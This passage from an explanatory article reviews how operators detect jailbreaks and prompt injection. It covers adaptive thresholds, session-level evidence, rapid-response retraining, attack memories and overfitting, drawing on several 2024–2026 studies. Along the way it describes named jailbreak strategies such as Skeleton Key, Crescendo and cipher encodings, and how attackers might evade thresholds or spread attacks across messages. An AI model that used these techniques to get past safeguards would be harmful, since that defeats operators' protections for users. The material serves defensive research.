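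The result holds however the traffic changes, even if an attacker chooses the order of the prompts. But as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, it is weaker than the usual guarantee because it applies only to the average over the whole stream. A service could flag every harmless prompt on one day in a hundred and none on the other 99, and still meet a 1% target.

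A larger step size lets the threshold adapt faster but makes it fluctuate more. The threshold also rises faster than it falls. Suppose it is 0.5 and a new programming tool produces a run of innocent prompts that score just under 0.6. With a step size of 0.005, the threshold rises above their scores after about 20 false alarms. Once those prompts stop, it takes about 2,000 harmless prompts to bring the threshold back down, and in the meantime the detector misses attacks it would previously have caught.

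The rule also needs the correct label for each prompt before it moves the threshold, but Leong notes that labels for live safety systems typically don't arrive in real time. An operator can reduce the labelling work by treating every unflagged prompt as harmless, since only about one in 20,000 in the invented service is a missed attack. The roughly 11,000 prompts flagged each day still need labels, or at least a random sample of them does. If the operator assumes that all flagged prompts are attacks, the threshold can only fall. If the operator assumes they are all harmless, the rule limits the total number of alarms, so a wave of attacks raises the threshold. If attacks made up 5% of traffic and alarms were held to 1%, the detector could catch at most a fifth of the attacks.

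A false positive rate can also stay steady while a detector gets worse at catching attacks. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compared fixed and online thresholds on multiple-choice questions, for which a system produced a shortlist of answers and missed if the right one was not on it. When the mix of questions changed, the fixed threshold's miss rate rose from 12.6% to 48.6%. The online rule's miss rate rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, because its threshold moved to keep the shortlists long, so the miss rate alone barely showed the change. Likewise, if a detector's false positive rate stays at 1% while its threshold climbs from 0.5 to 0.9, it is probably missing many more attacks. The threshold therefore needs monitoring too. The alarm that Qian and colleagues built for unseen attack sources is an alternative to moving the threshold. Attackers can also measure how a threshold moves if it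 follows a known rule, which is one reason to randomise it.

### Evidence from sessions and accounts

Attackers often try several prompts before one works, so a series of prompts can provide evidence that no single prompt does. Suppose that attackers' prompts set off a weak alarm 30% of the time and honest users' prompts 3% of the time. An attacker's prompt is ten times as likely as an honest user's to set off the alarm, and 0.72 times as likely not to (70% divided by 97%). If the prompts are independent, the operator can multiply these likelihood ratios across the series.

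The sequential probability ratio test sets two limits for the running product. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits the test to Wald (1945). A test that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly accuses 0.1% of honest users has an upper limit of about 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, and a lower limit of about 0.1 / 0.999, or 0.1. The table shows one invented session.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
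|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak alarm? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running product | 10 | 7.2 | 72 | 52 | 38 | 376 | 3,758 |

The product passes 900 at the seventh prompt, so the service acts. How often the test is right when it flags a user also depends on the base rate. If one session in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, the test flags 900 attackers and 999 honest users in a million sessions, so only 47% of its flags are correct. That might be enough to justify closer checks, but it is hardly enough to justify a suspension.

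Eight quiet prompts at the start would take the product below 0.1, and the test would stop and clear the session. Stopping early is useful for a single decision. *ConSol* (2025), for example, uses the test to decide whether one of a model's two most frequent answers really dominates. On a live service, however, an attacker could ask for eight recipes and start the attack after the test has stopped.

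*SafeDream* (2026), a method for detecting attacks spread over several messages, deals with this by keeping a running total that cannot fall below zero:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ).

Here Λₜ is the logarithm of the odds given by the risk score for message *t*, and κ is the average of Λₜ in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when *G* reaches a set level. Because *G* cannot fall below zero, an attacker cannot send harmless messages first to offset later harmful ones. However, an honest account will set off a false alarm if it stays open long enough.

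A different rule can cap that lifetime risk. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), which is about auditing language model providers, multiplies likelihood ratios across queries without resetting the product. If the auditor accuses a provider only when the product reaches 1/α, the chance of ever accusing an honest provider is at most α, however many queries the auditor examines. For accounts, a 0.1% risk would mean a limit of 1,000. But after 100 quiet prompts, an account in the earlier example would need 18 alarms in a row to reach it. This rule therefore protects long-standing customers better than the earlier one, but it reacts more slowly when one of their accounts turns hostile.

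This multiplication assumes that each prompt is independent evidence. Our legal researcher may spend an afternoon revising a system prompt and set off the same false alarm ten times, but those ten alarms are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The problem is worse when evidence is combined across an account rather than a session, because a person's job can affect their prompts for months.

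### Blocking sessions in Gandalf

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler rule that blocks the whole session after a set number of flags. Its data come from Gandalf, a public game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Players must enter the password to advance, so the game records which attacks worked without anyone having to judge the chatbot's replies.

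In October and November 2024, the researchers ran a version that randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: general chat, summarising text or talking about wizards. They collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions, where a session is one player's attempts at one level. Three levels, in random order, each used one defence, either a check for forbidden words, a second model that judged the exchange, or a long system prompt about protecting the password. A final level generally combined all three defences.

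Successful attackers usually made many attempts. Against GPT-4 in general chat, they needed an average of 1.4 attempts with no defence, 33.9 with the long system prompt and 86.6 with the combined defence. To test whether these repeated attempts could reveal an attacker, the researchers took successful sessions in which none of the three defences blocked the last prompt. They reran every prompt in these sessions through the defences and counted the flags. With the combined defence, blocking a session at its third flag would have stopped 75% of these otherwise undetected attacks.

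The 75% figure comes from replaying attacks by players who had no reason to avoid being flagged. If they had known that a third flag would end the session, they could have probed more carefully or started again under a new identity. The figure is therefore probably too high for attackers who know the rule.

To estimate how the defence would affect honest users, Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 general prompts and 60 borderline ones written to look suspicious, such as a question about how passkeys differ from passwords. With GPT-4, the combined defence flagged 1.9% of the general prompts and 26.3% of the borderline ones. Neither set contained real sessions, so the researchers assumed that each prompt in a session had the same independent chance of being flagged. The table shows the share of honest sessions that the service would block, calculated with their method for sessions of 10 and 30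 prompts.

| Session blocked at | 10 general prompts | 30 general prompts | 10 borderline prompts | 30 borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 17.5% | 43.8% | 95.3% | Over 99.9% |
| Second flag | 1.5% | 11.1% | 78.4% | 99.9% |
| Third flag | 0.1% | 1.9% | 51.3% | 99.3% |

Blocking users only at their third flag would hardly affect most people, but it would block nearly everyone who works on security for long enough. An operator who assumes flags are independent and looks only at averages would miss this. Suppose one user in 20 sends only borderline prompts and the rest send general ones. The rule would block 2.6% of ten-prompt sessions, but a calculation that gives every user the same average chance of a flag would predict only 0.3%.

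The researchers chose the number of flags by maximising (1 − λ) × the share of attackers stopped + λ × the share of honest sessions completed. With λ at 0.4 and borderline users, the best choice was two flags. This weighting doesn't account for how many attackers there are. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, a λ of 0.4 implies that one successful attacker does as much harm as blocking about 1,500 honest sessions. Some services might accept that trade-off for dangerous biology, but a shop shouldn't accept it for its customer-service bot.

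### Errors that no threshold can fix

Only a detector that ranks prompts better can reduce both false alarms and misses. Combining several defences can simply trade one kind of error for the other, even when it looks like an improvement. In a test on Gandalf players' final prompts and the borderline user prompts, blocking a prompt if any of the three defences flagged it stopped 87% of attacks and let 62% of legitimate prompts through. Blocking only if all three flagged it stopped 15% and let 99% through. With security and usability weighted equally, the first rule scored 0.75 and the second 0.57. The best rule, which considered which defences flagged the prompt, scored 0.79, a small gain over the first.

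Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on three detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest average false positive rates at that level of F1 were between 22.6% and 27.7%. On a wider set that included prompts written to be difficult, one version of their neural detector gave 62.8% of harmless prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more. With so few scores in between, moving the threshold across the middle of the range would change the result for hardly any harmless prompts.

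Tehabsim and colleagues found that resetting thresholds on real users' prompts brought false positives closer to the target, but also revealed that some detectors caught only a small share of certain types of attack, even when they ranked those attacks well overall. At the old thresholds, the detectors had flagged far more prompts of every kind, which partly hid this problem.

Moving the threshold is still useful as a stopgap. If a new jailbreak scores around 0.4, an operator can lower the threshold the same day and accept more false alarms, within the release policy's limits, until a retrained detector is ready. But if the jailbreak scores 0.02, below thousands of ordinary questions, the detector has to change.

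## Retraining the detector on newly observed attacks

Teaching a detector to recognise a new jailbreak usually starts when someone finds a suspected jailbreak that got through and confirms that it was one. A handful of examples is too few to train on, so a language model writes many variants, a step known as proliferation. For "Dev Mode v2", the variants might keep the fictitious developer mode but change the wording and the harmful question. Engineers then add harmless prompts, including some that look similar to the attack, such as a question about switching on developer mode on a phone. Without the similar ones, the detector could learn to flag anything that mentions developer modes. The engineers then train the detector, test the new version and release it if it passes.

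### Rapid response to six kinds of jailbreak

Peng and colleagues proposed this process in November 2024 under the name rapid response, which means blocking a whole class of attacks after observing a few examples. No defence had resisted determined attackers for long, so they suggested that operators put more effort into spotting new jailbreaks and reacting quickly. They tested the idea on six jailbreaking strategies and altered each one to imitate an attacker who adapts to the new defence.

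| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request until the target complies | Also misspells sensitive words, translates words and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or Python script for the model to complete | Hides it in a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to put a warning on harmful answers instead of refusing | Also tells the model how to begin its answer |
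| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages in leetspeak or Base64 |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

(Leetspeak swaps letters for digits that look like them, and Base64 is a standard way of encoding data as text.)

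For each strategy, the language model Llama-3.1-70B made 1,000 attempts to generate variants of the observed jailbreak. It first summarised how the jailbreak worked, then applied the same strategy to a different harmful request.

The researchers compared five ways of using the results. They fine-tuned an existing detector, Llama Guard 2, on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat. They also had a language model write regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of text. The model had up to five tries to write a pattern that matched the attack and no known harmless prompt. For the third method, they trained a simple classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other two methods involved no training. One gave the detector the five most similar stored attacks as examples each time it judged a prompt,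 and the other added a reminder about ethical principles to the end of the user's prompt.

After the defender had seen one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the rate of successful attacks more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the altered versions, averaged over three protected models. Regular expressions cut the rate more than 15-fold on the unaltered attacks, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than fine-tuning did.

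This is probably because both methods depend on features that the alterations change. A pattern that catches long runs of ASCII numbers won't match the dots and dashes of Morse code. The embedding classifier is a little more flexible, but only its final formula is trained on the attacks, while the small model that produces the embeddings stays fixed. If that model places Morse code far from ASCII codes, training the formula on one may not help it detect the other. Fine-tuning changes how the detector represents the prompt, and Llama Guard 2 has already been trained to recognise harmful requests, so it is more likely to learn what the two codes have in common.

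The 15-fold figure is the more useful of the two for an operator, since attackers change prompts that stop working. It is probably too high, though, because Peng and colleagues chose the alterations, and someone who could test prompts against the retrained detector might find better ones. Harmless users saw few extra refusals, but the harmless prompts used in training and testing all came from WildChat. The researchers acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had probably not seen WildChat, so part of the improvement may come from learning what those prompts look like.

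Rapid response also means that the first few attacks will succeed. That is tolerable if each success does little damage, or if an attacker needs many successes to do anything serious. The researchers say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where one answer could cause substantial harm.

### What the generated variants contribute

Proliferation accounts for most of fine-tuning's advantage. With one observed example per strategy and no variants, the fine-tuned detector let through about 12% of attacks, counting original and altered versions together. With 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. The training set without variants repeated the observed examples until it was just as large, so the gain came from variety rather than longer training. Proliferation helped regular expressions and the embedding classifier less, roughly halving the rate of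 successful attacks against each. The reminder added to the user's prompt did better than fine-tuning without variants, but hardly improved with more of them.

The strength of the model that writes the variants mattered less than the number of variants. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest instead of the weakest cut successful attacks on the fine-tuned detector by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. More capable models may refuse more often to write jailbreaks, or may write them in a style unlike the real attacks. An operator with a limited budget is therefore better off generating more variants before paying for a stronger model.

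Many of the variants were faulty. A Skeleton Key variant meant to request instructions for a bomb instead requested a device that could warn a community of an emergency. A Cipher variant meant to ask how to hack into a network decoded to a question about what steps would "ensure secure access" to one. If such variants go into the training set, the detector learns from innocent requests labelled as attacks. Some errors of this kind in a thousand variants evidently do little harm to the average result, but a mislabelled or planted example in the log would do more, because proliferation would copy the mistake hundreds of times.

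### Updating on unusual prompts

Rapid response requires a person or program to notice that a jailbreak succeeded. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step by updating a detector whenever it receives a prompt unlike those it was trained on. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant might, for instance, be asked how to drive through a toll point without paying. Their detector is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

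The detector turns each prompt *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*). Yang and colleagues calculate the average list μ for the safe prompts in the training data and another for the unsafe ones, along with a table Σ of how the numbers usually vary together. The distance from *x* to either average is

*d*(*x*) = √((*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt is from the average, relative to the normal spread. A difference of 5 therefore counts for much more in a number that usually varies by 1 than in one that usually varies by 10. If the smaller of a prompt's two distances is greater than 99% of those in the training data, the system treats the prompt as out of distribution and starts an update.

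In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, the trigger caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It therefore also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. In the invented service with 1,000,000 prompts a day, that rate would produce about 35,000 false triggers a day, compared with at most 1,000 real ones. The test may also have been easy, because Yang and colleagues trained the detector on ordinary prompts of fewer than 100 characters. Many jailbreak templates are much longer, so the trigger could do well partly by responding to length.

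The researchers updated the detector with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each update used one prompt and took 0.6 seconds. After every update, they tested the detector on 50 other attacks of the same kind. It reached its best catch rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), while versions of Llama Guard updated the same way needed a median of four. Fixed templates were the quickest to learn, and requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu took the longest.

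The light updates barely reduced the detector's existing performance. Its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed within 0.4 percentage points and ended at about 85%, compared with 80% when the researchers retrained all its weights. They also trained a single detector on the ten kinds of attack in turn, and it caught every test attack of each kind. They take this as evidence that it could still detect earlier attacks. However, they tested each kind only right after training on it, so the results don't show whether the detector could still catch the first kind after training on the tenth.

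A more serious limitation is that the prompts used for updating were all jailbreaks that the trigger had correctly flagged. A detector that learned to classify every unusual prompt as an attack would have scored 100% on this test, and the ordinary prompts would not have exposed the problem because none were unusual. A harmless question in Zulu about a toll invoice might have exposed it. On a live service, some unusual prompts would be harmless, and an automatic update that labelled them as attacks would make the same mistake as careless self-training.

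### Sangfor's update loop

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a retraining loop that has been part of a commercial product since April 2026. Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, sells the detector, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The loop deals with two kinds of failure. In one, a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a request for explosives in classical Chinese. In the other, the wording is ordinary but the detector has not learned about the harm. For example, a bank complained that the detector was letting through requests for help with gambling. Not all of these prompts are attacks in the sense used so far, since somebody who repeats dangerous advice about a gas leak may be mistaken.

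To find unfamiliar harms, the system converts each conversation *x* into an embedding φ(*x*) and compares it with the ten most similar items *x′* in the training data:

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) × the sum of (1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x′*))) over those ten items.

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a conversation much like its neighbours scores close to 0. The threshold is the score that only 1% of the training items exceed when the system compares each with the rest. If the invented service's traffic resembled its training data, about 10,000 prompts a day would still exceed the threshold. Sangfor's system therefore groups similar conversations and shows people only groups of at least 30. The company's defenders then decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

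Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so people find them through customers' reports, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. For either kind of failure, the team writes a description of what the threat includes and excludes, and collects at least 30 examples. The gambling description, for example, covers text that helps or encourages people to gamble, but exempts discussion of gambling as a social problem.

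#### Generating and checking the training data

When a new form of attack appears, a language model works out rewriting rules from examples of it. For attacks in classical Chinese, one such rule is to replace explicit terms with historical allusions. The system applies the rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Each rewritten request keeps its original label, because the rules are supposed to change only the form. The detector therefore trains on both harmless and harmful questions in classical Chinese, so that it can't treat the style itself as proof of an attack.

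For a new harm, language models imitate the examples and also write harmless prompts on the same subject. One harmful prompt asks which staking system for a dice game is more scientific, and its harmless counterpart asks how banks can detect illegal flows of money. If the harmless prompts were on unrelated subjects, the detector could get every answer right by blocking the whole subject of the harmful ones. Three models share the writing, partly because any one of them would refuse some of the requests. They produce about 4,000 prompts per threat, half of them harmful, and mostly divided equally between Chinese and English. An automatic judge checks each label against the boundary the human team drew and sends failures back for rewriting. That step might have caught the harmless "bomb" request in Peng and colleagues' data.

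The system trains on only some of the 4,000 prompts. It runs each prompt through the current detector eight times and treats the prompt as hard if the detector gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It keeps every hard prompt, then adds easy prompts equal to half the number of hard ones on the side the detector handles better, and a quarter on the side it handles worse.

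Before its update on gambling, the detector caught only 42.6% of the harmful prompts, so most of the hard prompts were harmful. The reported totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful prompts and 560 hard harmless ones. The system would have added about 380 easy harmful prompts and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740. By contrast, the detector caught 97.4% of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play.

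The table shows how different choices of training data affected the two updates.

| Training data for the new threat | Gambling: caught | Gambling: false positives | Role-play: caught | Role-play: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 prompts | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard prompts only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
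| Hard, plus easy ones equal to half the hard ones on the weaker side and a quarter on the stronger | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Hard, plus easy ones equal to a quarter of the hard ones on the weaker side and half on the stronger | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Sangfor's worst new version of the detector was the one trained only on the hard prompts. Piet and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance when they retrained only on uncertain prompts, but there the detector's own wrong labels were an obvious possible cause. Sangfor's labels had passed a separate check, so a detector apparently needs some easy examples even when the labels are good.

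Sangfor's chosen mix, in the last row, did about as well as the full 4,000 prompts. Its lead on gambling is only nine prompts out of 756, so its main benefit is needing 31% to 44% less new data. The evidence for using the higher rate on the stronger side comes mostly from gambling, where the reverse produced over five times as many false positives, while on role-play it produced slightly fewer.

#### The release rule

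For each update, Sangfor trains a new detector from the base model on all the data kept from earlier rounds, while AdaptiveGuard keeps adjusting the detector already in use. Starting again takes more computing time, but engineers can discard a bad version without carrying its mistakes into the next. Training on the old data also helps the detector keep recognizing older threats.

The system then chooses what to do from the new version's F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

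| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate the data again |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Train further with reinforcement learning, then test again |

Reinforcement learning here rewards the detector for correct answers and penalises a miss more than a false alarm. It fixed two of the six updates that the paper describes in detail, raising the score on classical Chinese from 92.65 to 96.65 and on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44. If the system fails twice against a threat, people take over.

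A written rule makes it harder to release a weak update in a hurry, but this one has two gaps. First, F1 depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the test. The test for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful prompts and 56 harmless ones, so a detector that caught all the harmful prompts could flag 13 of the harmless ones, or 23%, and still score above 95. The actual update made only two mistakes on that test. Second, the rule compares each version only with the one before it, so three releases in a row could each lose five points on the same earlier threat. This did not happen in practice, and the score on classical Chinese never fell below 95 in the five later versions.

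More importantly, the rule sets no limit on false positives in ordinary traffic. F1 held fairly steady on the six public test sets that Ming and colleagues track, but when attacks are as rare as they are in real traffic, a detector with a good F1 can still raise mostly false alarms. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by resetting the threshold after training to keep the refusal rate steady, and Sangfor could do the same.

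#### Results in production

A typical update takes about 16 hours. People spend two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples, and the system spends about five hours generating data, three checking it and six training. Adding reinforcement learning brings the total to about 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand, so the new process takes 18% to 60% of the old time. These figures exclude the time an attack goes unnoticed before the team has a threat to confirm.

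From April to June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, and the system dealt with 14. The team could previously handle three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which went back to the human team after two failures. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the models that generate the training data, which write poorly in such languages. Attackers can get a usable translation from the same models, so they could exploit this weakness deliberately.

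On the six threats the paper reports in detail, the final version had F1 scores between 96 and 99, compared with 22 to 84 for the starting version. It also scored above 92 on three sets of attacks reproduced from other researchers' published methods, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's own traffic. But Sangfor's staff and their collaborators ran the whole evaluation. They picked threats that had got past their detector and wrote some of the harmless test prompts. They also appear to have used the reported test scores to decide whether a version was ready for release, which would inflate those scores somewhat. They published the nine test sets, so outsiders can check the classification results, but not the figures on time saved or threats closed.

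### Threats that never trigger an update

A detector can learn only from attacks that trigger an update, and the three systems differ most in which attacks they miss. Rapid response starts from a reply that somebody has recognised as harmful. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, an automatic judge decided which attacks had succeeded, and its verdicts were treated as correct. On a live service, any successful attack that the judge missed would never reach the training set. Automatic judges did poorly on the difficult replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so these could be a large share of the attacks worth learning from.

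AdaptiveGuard overlooks harmful prompts that look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, its trigger never fired on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, or on dangerous safety advice. Its F1 scores on those two were 18.8 and 70.1, against about 99 for Sangfor's detector. On the other four threats, it flagged 20% to 60% of the prompts. Even when the researchers gave it the full set of generated prompts to learn from, it did worse than Sangfor's detector. A competitor ran this comparison, and Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard to catch jailbreaks, not false statements. Still, the result follows from the design, since the trigger measures how unusual a prompt is, and a plain sentence about a gas leak is not unusual.

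Sangfor's novelty score can detect a new subject in plain language, but it may miss a new harm within a familiar subject. For example, advice to turn on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which could cause an explosion, is very close in meaning to the correct advice to open a window. If the training data already covers gas leaks, the dangerous advice might not score as novel. The system also ignores groups of fewer than 30 conversations, so an attacker who uses a method only a few times will escape detection unless a person notices. It does not yet handle attacks spread over several messages.

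These blind spots only partly overlap, so an operator could reasonably use all three kinds of trigger and customers' complaints. Each would send more prompts to human reviewers. Ming and colleagues deliberately keep human review, partly because it makes the loop harder to poison, and the two hours it takes per threat seem modest.

### Storing attacks instead of retraining

Some defences skip the training and keep a searchable memory of past attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the operator stores the embedding of each known attack and flags any new prompt that is similar enough to one of them. Adding an attack takes moments. Peng and colleagues tried a similar method that gives the detector the five most similar attacks before it classifies a prompt. It held up better on altered attacks than regular expressions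 or the embedding classifier, but not as well as fine-tuning.

An attack has to occur before anyone can store it, and a reworded version may no longer match the stored one. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) therefore keeps a second store, with summaries of jailbreak strategies from research papers and technical reports, so that a prompt that resembles no stored attack can still match a strategy.

Leng, Zhang and Zhang's *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (2025) describes a detector that stores the protected model's internal activity for both attacks and harmless prompts, and labels a new prompt according to which group it is closer to. One language model then drafts a reply, and another checks whether the label makes sense. New entries go into a short-term memory that the detector does not search, and the system moves only those it classifies as new attacks or good examples to long-term memory.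 Detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the memory could grow, but stayed flat when the memory was fixed.

The memory did not always help, however. In a test of the system's separate parts, removing the memory comparison raised the share of Base64 attacks caught from 60% to 88%, but lowered the share of PAIR attacks caught from 76% to 57%. A wrong match in the memory can evidently mislead the models that check it. The full system caught 92% of Zulu attacks when protecting one model, but only 19% to 65% when protecting the other four. Rare languages were therefore a problem for Leng and colleagues, AdaptiveGuard and Sangfor, despite their very different methods.

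A memory that contains only attacks tends to block harmless prompts that resemble them. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by storing each attack pattern with a description of similar requests that the detector should allow. For example, an entry about people who use fiction to ask for weapons instructions also lists brainstorming about safety procedures as allowed. On tasks for a tool-using AI agent, the full system refused 6.3% of harmless requests, while a version without this pairing refused 26.2% and let slightly more attacks through.

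Choi and colleagues also tested the memory as it learned. They gave it examples of five kinds of attack, then a stream of prompts, half harmful and half harmless, that included a sixth kind. The system classified each prompt before learning from it, and a separate language model judged whether the classification was right. They repeated this for six attacks in two settings, a chatbot and a tool-using agent. The score that combines both kinds of error improved clearly in 11 of the 12 streams, but false refusals also rose in 11. The biggest change was for a persuasion attack on the agent, where successful attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5% and refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. In the chatbot setting, false refusals rose by at most three percentage points.

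Those results depend on a stream in which each harmful prompt already had a harmless lookalike. The operator of a live service would have to write one for every new attack, as Sangfor's system does. All the harmless prompts in the stream were such lookalikes, so the false refusal rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

People can read a stored entry, unlike a retrained detector, and can delete the entry at once if it starts blocking innocent customers. Sangfor would need another six hours of training to remove a bad batch from its detector. An operator could therefore use a memory to block a new jailbreak during the 16 to 24 hours before a retrained detector is ready, then remove the entry if the new detector catches the attack without it.

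## Overfitting to past attacks

A detector overfits when it learns the wording, format or source of logged attacks instead of what makes them attacks. For example, a detector retrained on variants of "Dev Mode v2" might flag any mention of a developer mode.

Overfitting can cause three problems. Suppose a detector is updated on attacks that mention a developer mode. It may miss a new family of attacks that relies on a different method and never mentions one. It may flag harmless prompts that share surface features with attacks, such as a question about developer mode on a phone, an error researchers call over-defence. It may also start to miss attacks it caught before the update, such as role-play jailbreaks. A detector can have any of these problems without the others, so each needs its own test.

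### Misses on unfamiliar attacks

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how far ordinary tests overstate a detector's ability. He collected 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the internal activity of four language models. In the ordinary test, he trained and tested the probes on prompts from every dataset. In the stricter test, he trained them on all but one dataset and tested them on that one. He measured AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. In the stricter test, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 8 to 16.5 percentage points for the other three models.

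Results for single datasets varied much more. The Llama probe caught 99.5% of the attacks in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, but only 79.4% when Mosscap was absent from training. On a set of harmless emails from the company Enron, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by barely a point. (The two tests used different samples, so these gaps are approximate.)

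A likely reason is that six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A probe can therefore often classify a prompt correctly by detecting only which dataset it came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the same internal activity, and it was right 89% of the time. He does not claim to have proved the cause, and a gap of 12.5 points remained on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. An operator's own training set can easily have the same flaw if the attacks come from red-teaming exercises and the harmless prompts come from ordinary traffic.

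*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) gives an extreme example from an independent developer's test of their own tool. One detector, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a benchmark generated for the project, but scored 0 on 50 separately generated business documents, 30 of which contained hidden instructions.

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to measure misses and false alarms separately under several kinds of change. Its main collection has 35,000 prompts. They never split paraphrases of the same prompt between the training and test data, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognising a reworded prompt. They added test sets for disguised attacks, unfamiliar subjects, unusual formats and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They trained three detectors on the main collection and also tested four existing ones.

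The three trained detectors caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of 405 attacks disguised with swapped digits, lookalike letters or invisible characters. Because the training data contained the same tricks, this result is weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch new disguises.

The detectors had more trouble with unfamiliar subjects. DistilBERT, the smaller of the two neural detectors, caught at least 99% of attacks that used medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but only 43.5% of those that used programming vocabulary. The word-weighting detector caught 91.6% of the programming attacks, but it flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts. An operator who saw only one combined score for each detector would not know whether to expect missed attacks or false alarms on legal texts.

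### False alarms on harmless lookalikes

Shire and Kim selected 872 harmless prompts that resemble attacks from public collections, on security, instructions and similar subjects, and wrote another 600 to be difficult. DeBERTa, the larger neural detector, flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but 31.4% of the public lookalikes and 48.1% of the written ones. Bad labels can't explain this, since a second reviewer, working blind, agreed with the labels on 199 of 200 prompts. These prompts were unusually difficult, though, and a live service would flag a smaller share of harmless prompts unless its customers mostly discussed security.

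The form of a prompt strongly affected whether DeBERTa flagged it. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public lookalikes that contained an explicit instruction such as "act as a...", compared with 24.7% of the rest. Adding an official-looking opening to harmless lookalikes led it to flag 91.8% of them. Two general safety classifiers flagged only 15% and 18% of the full set of lookalikes, but caught fewer than half of the attacks in the ordinary test. The problem also occurs without learning. A list of handwritten patterns caught 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test and still flagged 22.9% of the lookalikes.

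*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how individual words affect guards. The study ran five existing guards on 113 harmless prompts, each containing words common in attacks, both with and without those words.

| Guard | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
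| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for 30 percentage points of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of PromptGuard 2's, but almost none of Deepset's, since that detector flagged nearly everything with or without them. The paper's larger claim, that a single word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, comes from a comparison with a different set of prompts. Removing the words from the same prompts is a fairer test, and the largest effect it found was 30 points. Deleting a few suspicious words from a detector's vocabulary would evidently not fix most of these guards.

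### Abilities lost in an update

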